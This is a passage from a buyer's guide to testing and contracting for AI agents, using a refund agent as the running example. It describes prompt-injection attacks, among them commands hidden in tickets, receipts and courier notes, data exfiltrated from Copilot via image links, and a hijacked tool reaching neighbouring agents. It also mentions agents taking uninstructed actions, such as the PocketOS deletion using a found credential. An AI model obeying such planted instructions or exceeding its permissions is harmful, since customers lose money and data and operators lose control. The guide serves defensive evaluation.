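| Product test report | Tester, date, model and harness versions, connected tools, permissions, number of attempts and successes, serious findings still open |
| Component list | Models, packages, MCP servers, skills and stored tokens, and who runs each |
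| Data-flow map | Every system and outside company that receives data, what it receives and how long it keeps it |
| Log export | For each action, who asked for it, which agent acted, the tool, the destination, any approval and the result |
| Revocation | How to stop a run, how to cancel its credentials and how quickly each step works |
| Control over new actions | A setting that keeps new tools and write permissions off until the customer enables them |

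If a vendor has tested only one configuration, its report should name it, so that the customer knows what it still has to test.

For the component list, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers to a template from the US cyber agency CISA, which sets out the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. The template is for software in general, so a buyer has to ask for the agent's other parts by name.

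The data-flow map for a refund agent might show that a customer's ticket goes to the vendor's harness, then to the model supplier, then to a second model that reviews the proposed refund, and then to a company that stores logs. Any of them could lose the data. The map should also show less obvious ways data can leave, such as image links and web searches, which researchers used to get data out of Copilot.

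Exported logs should go to storage the customer controls, so the customer can look for problems without waiting for the vendor to find them.

A buyer can test revocation in an afternoon by starting a long task, cancelling the agent's access halfway through and noting when its last action takes effect. OpenAI advises checking that delegated work also stops, so the test should include a task that the agent has partly passed to another service.

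OpenAI also suggests asking the suppliers of an agent's tools for past security audits and a threat model, which describes who might attack the product and how. Buyers can just as reasonably ask the agent's own vendor, including OpenAI, for the same documents.

### What a large buyer can negotiate

A large customer can ask for the full penetration test report under a confidentiality agreement, and for permission to run its own test. It can also ask for advance notice of model changes (30 days, for example), early access to the new version, and the right to keep the old one until the new one passes the customer's tests. A vendor that uses another company's model can't promise to keep a version its supplier is withdrawing, but it can pass on the supplier's notice the same day. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice afterwards.

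Notice of a change is useful only if the customer retests. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer at 1Password, recommends automatically running a fixed series of attacks after every model update, prompt change or new configuration, and having people review only the results that have changed. A small company can do a modest version of this with fifty saved tickets. If its contract doesn't entitle it to notice, it can run them every week.

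The contract should also set a time limit for reporting incidents, such as 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for details. The limit should start when the vendor has reason to suspect an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent at least 29 days on "validating and investigating" after recording the breach, which a limit starting at the end of an investigation would have allowed. The vendor also needs a named contact to notify, with staff covering that role every day, because OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox.

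The definition of an incident is harder to settle because, unlike in an ordinary cyber incident, an agent can cause harm with valid credentials and no attacker. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of more than 80 comments sent to NIST in March 2026, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said existing federal definitions don't fit this case.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes harm caused by a prompt injection, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions.

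A contract that copied the older definition might not cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS, and one that copied the new definition might not cover a stolen mailbox. The wording in OpenAI's guide covers both by referring to a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect.

The agencies' ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test very capable agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for a security vendor, but the criticism is fair with respect to customers, because voluntary practices give them no right to a warning. Customers can get that right through a contract.

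### Who pays when the agent causes harm

Software contracts commonly limit a vendor's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If an agent that costs $30,000 a year discloses customer records and the buyer spends $400,000 putting it right, the buyer would bear at least $370,000 of that. The cost of notifying customers may count as an indirect loss, in which case the vendor would owe even less.

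Large buyers sometimes obtain a higher liability cap for data breaches. Dividing liability by who controls each part of the system may be more useful. The vendor would pay if a documented limit failed, if credentials it stored were stolen, or if it gave notice late. The customer would pay for harm caused by access it granted against the vendor's written advice.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when an agent follows a planted instruction without exceeding its permissions. The vendor could not have made the model immune, and the customer may have needed to grant those permissions for the work. Because each can plausibly blame the other after an incident, the parties should agree in advance on who bears such losses, perhaps by sharing them up to a fixed sum. Regardless of the contract, the customer can reduce the possible loss by setting its own payment limits.

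### Whether customers can carry the responsibility

Vendors such as OpenAI say they share responsibility for security with the customer, who is accountable for access and approvals. There is a good case for this, because only the customer knows that a $40 refund is routine and a $4,000 refund needs a manager's approval, and a vendor cannot stop an administrator from connecting an agent to every mailbox in the company.

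Critics reply that customers cannot assess the risk they are accepting because they can't inspect the model, rarely see test results for the finished product and may not learn when the model or product changes. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that some of the infrastructure may be opaque to the customer. A ten-person firm that buys a support agent has no one who could judge how well the agent resists attack.

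Wang wants vendors to build isolated tools, narrow and short-lived credentials, enforced rules and full logs into their platforms, so that customers don't need custom engineering to get these basic protections. Her company sells credential management, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If every customer needs the same protection, a vendor can build it better than each customer could separately.

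It is fair to hold a party responsible only for what it understands and can control. Customers can reasonably be held responsible for permissions and business rules if the product lets them set narrow ones and the vendor has explained what they do, but not for a model's hidden weaknesses or a faulty approval setting. A vendor that withholds test results therefore has a weak case for saying that its customers accepted the risk.

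### What no vendor can promise

No vendor can guarantee immunity to prompt injection, and a salesperson who promises it either misunderstands the problem or has defined it very narrowly. According to the Technology Policy Institute, commenters rejected the idea that a model's refusal can serve as a control, and two research groups cited adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time.

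A vendor also can't guarantee that the agent will make no errors, that a new model will handle every request as the old one did, or that monitoring will catch every incident. And it can't undo a disclosure once a stranger has read the data.

A vendor can promise what its ordinary software will do, so buyers should ask it to restate claims about the model's behaviour as claims about that software wherever possible. For example, no vendor can guarantee that the agent will never be tricked into a large refund, but it can promise that the payment tool rejects every refund above $50, whatever the agent requests. A customer can test and enforce that promise. Any claim that cannot be restated this way, such as one about the quality of the agent's judgement, needs test results and an error rate.

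### What certificates and standards check

Buyers often ask for a certificate because it is easier to read than a test report. The forms of assurance they are likely to encounter differ a good deal in what they cover, and some aren't certificates.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Gap for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Established audit report | The vendor's general security controls | The agent's behaviour |
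| ISO 27001 | Established certificate | How the company manages information security | The agent's behaviour |
| ISO 42001 | Established certificate | How the company manages its AI work | Attack tests and limits on particular tools |
| AIUC-1 | Private certificate launched in 2025 | Controls for a chosen agent, with regular attack tests | Agents, tools and versions outside the chosen scope |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition | A list of common risks | Whether a product has dealt with them |
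| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Work in progress | Voluntary guidelines, protocols and research | No certificate |
| CAISI's summary of responses | Published in May 2026 | Opinions on threats, defences and the government's role | No requirements for vendors |

A vendor can describe its product as "aligned with OWASP" or "following NIST" without anyone having examined the product. The OWASP list is still a good starting point for questions, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends OWASP's work for planning defences. A buyer could ask for one test result for each risk on the list.

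A briefing covered by Help Net Security found ISO 42001 and NIST's general AI risk framework too broad for agents. Both call for risk committees and documents, but not for checks on the values an agent passes to its tools or tests of whether one agent's failure can spread to others. The briefing came from the consortium behind AIUC-1, a competing product, but Zeltser, who is no advocate for AIUC-1, draws the same distinction in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

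AIUC-1, a certification standard created by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to what a buyer needs. It has more than 50 controls and requires an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. But it does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools it has. A vendor could have one version certified that reads help pages, then sell another that also changes customer accounts.

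AIUC also has conflicting interests. It writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, while vendors choose their own auditors. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that a careless certificate would cost their insurance business money. This gives AIUC an incentive to be careful, but only about losses the policies cover.

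BSI, the British standards body, now audits vendors' policies and operational controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Using an established auditor adds some credibility to those audits, but AIUC still runs the attack tests. A buyer should ask which tools, model versions and data flows the certificate covers, and request the latest quarterly results.

Nobody yet knows whether certified vendors have fewer incidents than uncertified ones. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study has compared the two. For now, a certificate can save a buyer some questions about the vendor, but it can't replace a trial of the agent.

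### Government guidance and legal rights

American standards for agents are still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes a plan for security evaluations that would help customers compare products. NIST is also writing detailed lists of security controls for different kinds of AI system, but on 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed those for agents only as proposed use cases.

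The title reflects an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives CAISI's new name as CAISSI. Buyers searching for current guidance may need both sets of terms.

The most practical recent document, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), lists ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, so a buyer can ask vendors which ones their product meets but shouldn't expect all ten.

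The joint guidance from Australia and its partners is stricter about what to connect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, last modified in September), advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering other remedies for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process.

Some laws give buyers a right to evidence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 requires their contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier processes data, how the firm can recover it and what help the supplier gives in an incident. For services that support a critical or important function, the contract must also include notice periods, an exit plan, and rights for the firm and its regulator to inspect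 and audit the supplier.

These duties fall on the financial firm, so it cannot lawfully sign without the terms, which strengthens its bargaining position. DORA doesn't specify an attack test for agents, so the firm still has to decide what to inspect.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to more companies. A vendor that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must give the customer the information needed to show compliance, must allow audits, and must report any personal data breach without undue delay. That reporting duty would not cover a mistaken payment that exposes no personal data, so the contract has to require the vendor to report those too.

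### A trial for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to read refund requests, look up the orders, apply the refund policy and pay. Before the trial, the retailer lists the serious errors, which might be paying the wrong person, paying too much or twice, showing one customer's data to another, and reporting a refund that never happened. A clumsy reply or an unnecessary referral to a clerk is minor. If staff decide which errors are serious after seeing the results, they may be tempted to excuse the failures.

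The trial runs in a copy of the real system. The copy has invented customers, a payment service in test mode and a mail server that stores messages instead of sending them. The model version, harness, tools and permissions match those the retailer plans to use. Staff also search the machine for live credentials, since the agent at PocketOS found one in an unrelated file. They restore the copy after each run so that one run doesn't affect the next.

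1. Ordinary cases. The agent handles 300 requests, with personal details replaced, that the retailer has drawn at random from the past year. Two employees check the correct outcome of each in advance, because wrong answer keys have spoiled several published tests. Software then compares the payments with those outcomes.
2. Repeated runs. The agent handles another 60 requests five times each, with some of them reworded. The retailer looks for requests that succeed only sometimes, and for features they share.
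3. Injected faults. In the most important case, the payment service makes the refund but its reply gets lost. The agent should check the ledger or hand the case to a clerk, not pay again. Other cases include an expired token, an outdated policy document and two customers with the same name.
4. Planted instructions. Testers hide commands in the request, an attached receipt, the customer's name and a note from the courier. They can revise their attacks after seeing the results, with a budget of perhaps 200 attempts for each goal, such as sending money to a new card.
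5. Direct tests of the limits. Testers leave out the model and use the agent's own credential to request things it must never do, such as a refund above the limit, a second refund on one order or a look-up of an unrelated customer.

The last step shows what would happen if an attacker had complete control of the model. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so each forbidden request should fail every time, and a single success means the limit doesn't work. By contrast, the retailer can expect the model to follow some of the planted instructions. These attacks count as contained if the limits stop every serious effect.

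A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate suggests two more tests. A company gives a support agent another supplier's scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's access. An attacker takes over the tool and exploits permissions that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Testers can withdraw a permission during a task and see whether the next request fails. They can also try the ticket tool's credential on the payment service.

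The retailer may find that the agent sometimes issues a refund twice when a reply is lost. The retailer can prevent this without waiting for a better model by giving each refund a unique reference number, so that the payment service can recognise the repeat and refuse it.

### How many clean runs are enough

If the agent makes no serious error in the 300 ordinary cases, its true error rate could still be above zero. A simple calculation shows how high it could plausibly be. If each run has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

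(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes a test without an error, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3 divided by the number of runs. So 300 clean runs support a claim of "under 1%", and 3,000 support "under 0.1%". If the true rate were 1%, only about one trial in twenty would get through 300 runs without an error.

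Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes a very large trial. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. A buyer would need 3,000 runs without a failure to support the lower figure and 300,000 to support the higher one. Few refund teams need that much reliability, but if the serious error rate were just under 1%, a retailer with 10,000 refunds a month could still see almost a hundred serious errors each month.

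One serious error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 300 runs with one such error support only a claim that the serious error rate is under 1.6%. The count restarts at zero if the vendor fixes the fault or the model version changes, because the earlier runs tested a different product.

Runs also have to be independent and resemble real work. The 60 repeated requests produce 300 runs, but if the agent always treats the same request the same way, the trial has effectively tested only 60 cases. The rule would then support a serious error rate of "under 5%" instead of "under 1%". Requests from June may not represent returns after Christmas. If the retailer's checks catch only half of all serious errors, 300 runs with no detected serious errors support "under 2%".

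### Why the rule fails against attackers

The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble a random sample of those in the trial, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose an unusual phrase that no honest customer ever uses makes the agent send a refund to the wrong card. The agent could pass 3,000 ordinary runs, or 3 million, without encountering the phrase. An attacker who finds it can use it in every request, and the failure rate for those requests could be close to 100%.

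Applying the rule to attack attempts doesn't solve the problem. If 300 planted instructions all fail, the result shows only that the agent resisted the attacks those testers wrote. The next attacker may know a technique none of them tried, or may learn from each refusal.

A retailer should report ordinary runs as an error rate with a stated limit and, separately, attack tests as a list of what the testers tried, how long they spent and which enforced limits held. For attacks that nobody has thought of, the retailer has to rely on a cap on the possible loss.

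### From read-only access to capped payments

An agent that passes the trial gets limited access to the live system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. The amounts below are examples for a retailer whose typical refund is about $25.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
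|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read live requests and linked orders, and record the refund it would make | 300 randomly chosen proposals without a serious error |
| Payment after approval | Prepare a refund, which a clerk approves after seeing the payee, amount and reason | Few corrections, and clerks who catch deliberately wrong refunds |
| Capped payment | Refund up to $50 to the original payment method, once per order and up to $1,000 a day in total | 3,000 checked refunds without a serious error |
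| Wider payment | Use a higher cap for one type of request | Separate results for that type |

The read-only stage uses real requests, which can reveal problems that the copy did not contain and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads, so the limits on records and outgoing messages must already be in place.

In the second stage, supervisors occasionally add a wrong refund to the queue, before any money can move, to check whether clerks are still reading what they approve. If the clerks approve it, the approval step isn't giving the retailer the protection it relies on.

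The third stage takes at least 75 days, because a daily limit of $1,000 allows about 40 refunds at $25 each and the stage requires 3,000 checked refunds. That is a reasonable wait for a decision about unattended payments, even if it is slow for a sales forecast. If staff check the account each working morning, an attack that begins after Friday's check could cost about $3,000 before the next check on Monday.

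A company that strictly follows the joint government guidance might stop earlier or not start at all. Small refunds may count as low-risk, but customer records are hard to describe as non-sensitive. The retailer should record that it is departing from the guidance, why it accepts the remaining risk and which manager is accountable for it.

### When to refuse or withdraw access

Good results in one area can hide a dangerous failure in another if a company simply averages its scores. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness index with rules against this. The index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on behaviour, the quality of its instructions and data, compliance, and the company's ability to control it. With equal weights,

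score = (behaviour × context × compliance × control)^(1/4)

An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of 76 but gets only about 64 on this scale. A critical failure, such as unsafe use of a tool, caps the score below the level needed for release. Missing evidence also blocks release.

Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that calculates the index. The validation used that software's own test cases, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts failures in live use. But a buyer can adopt the blocking rules without the score.

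A buyer should refuse write access if any of these applies:

- The vendor will not state which version and permissions it tested.
- The customer cannot narrow the agent's access to what the task needs.
- A forbidden request succeeded in the direct tests.
- Staff cannot stop the agent and cancel its credentials themselves.
- The customer cannot get a usable record of the agent's actions.
- The worst possible action is irreversible, and nothing outside the model limits it.
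- Nobody at the company has agreed to answer for the agent.

If only the first condition applies, read-only access to harmless data may be acceptable while the company runs its own tests. The last condition is the easiest to fix, and the company should delay the purchase until it is fixed.

The company should set conditions for withdrawing access it has already granted, and staff should be able to act on them without calling a meeting. The agent should return to read-only access the same day after a serious error, a gap in the logs, a payment above a limit, or the introduction of an untested model version or write action. If credentials may have leaked, or if a cancelled token still works, the company should disconnect the agent completely. A late incident notice from the vendor justifies a contract review, and a second is a good reason to leave the vendor.

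OpenAI recommends practising the response before an agent gets broad autonomy, including a drill in which someone tries to transfer sensitive data. The retailer also needs enough trained clerks to process refunds by hand, or managers will hesitate to switch the agent off on a busy day. The agent has to pass the tests for the fault that caused the withdrawal before it regains access, starting again at the read-only stage.
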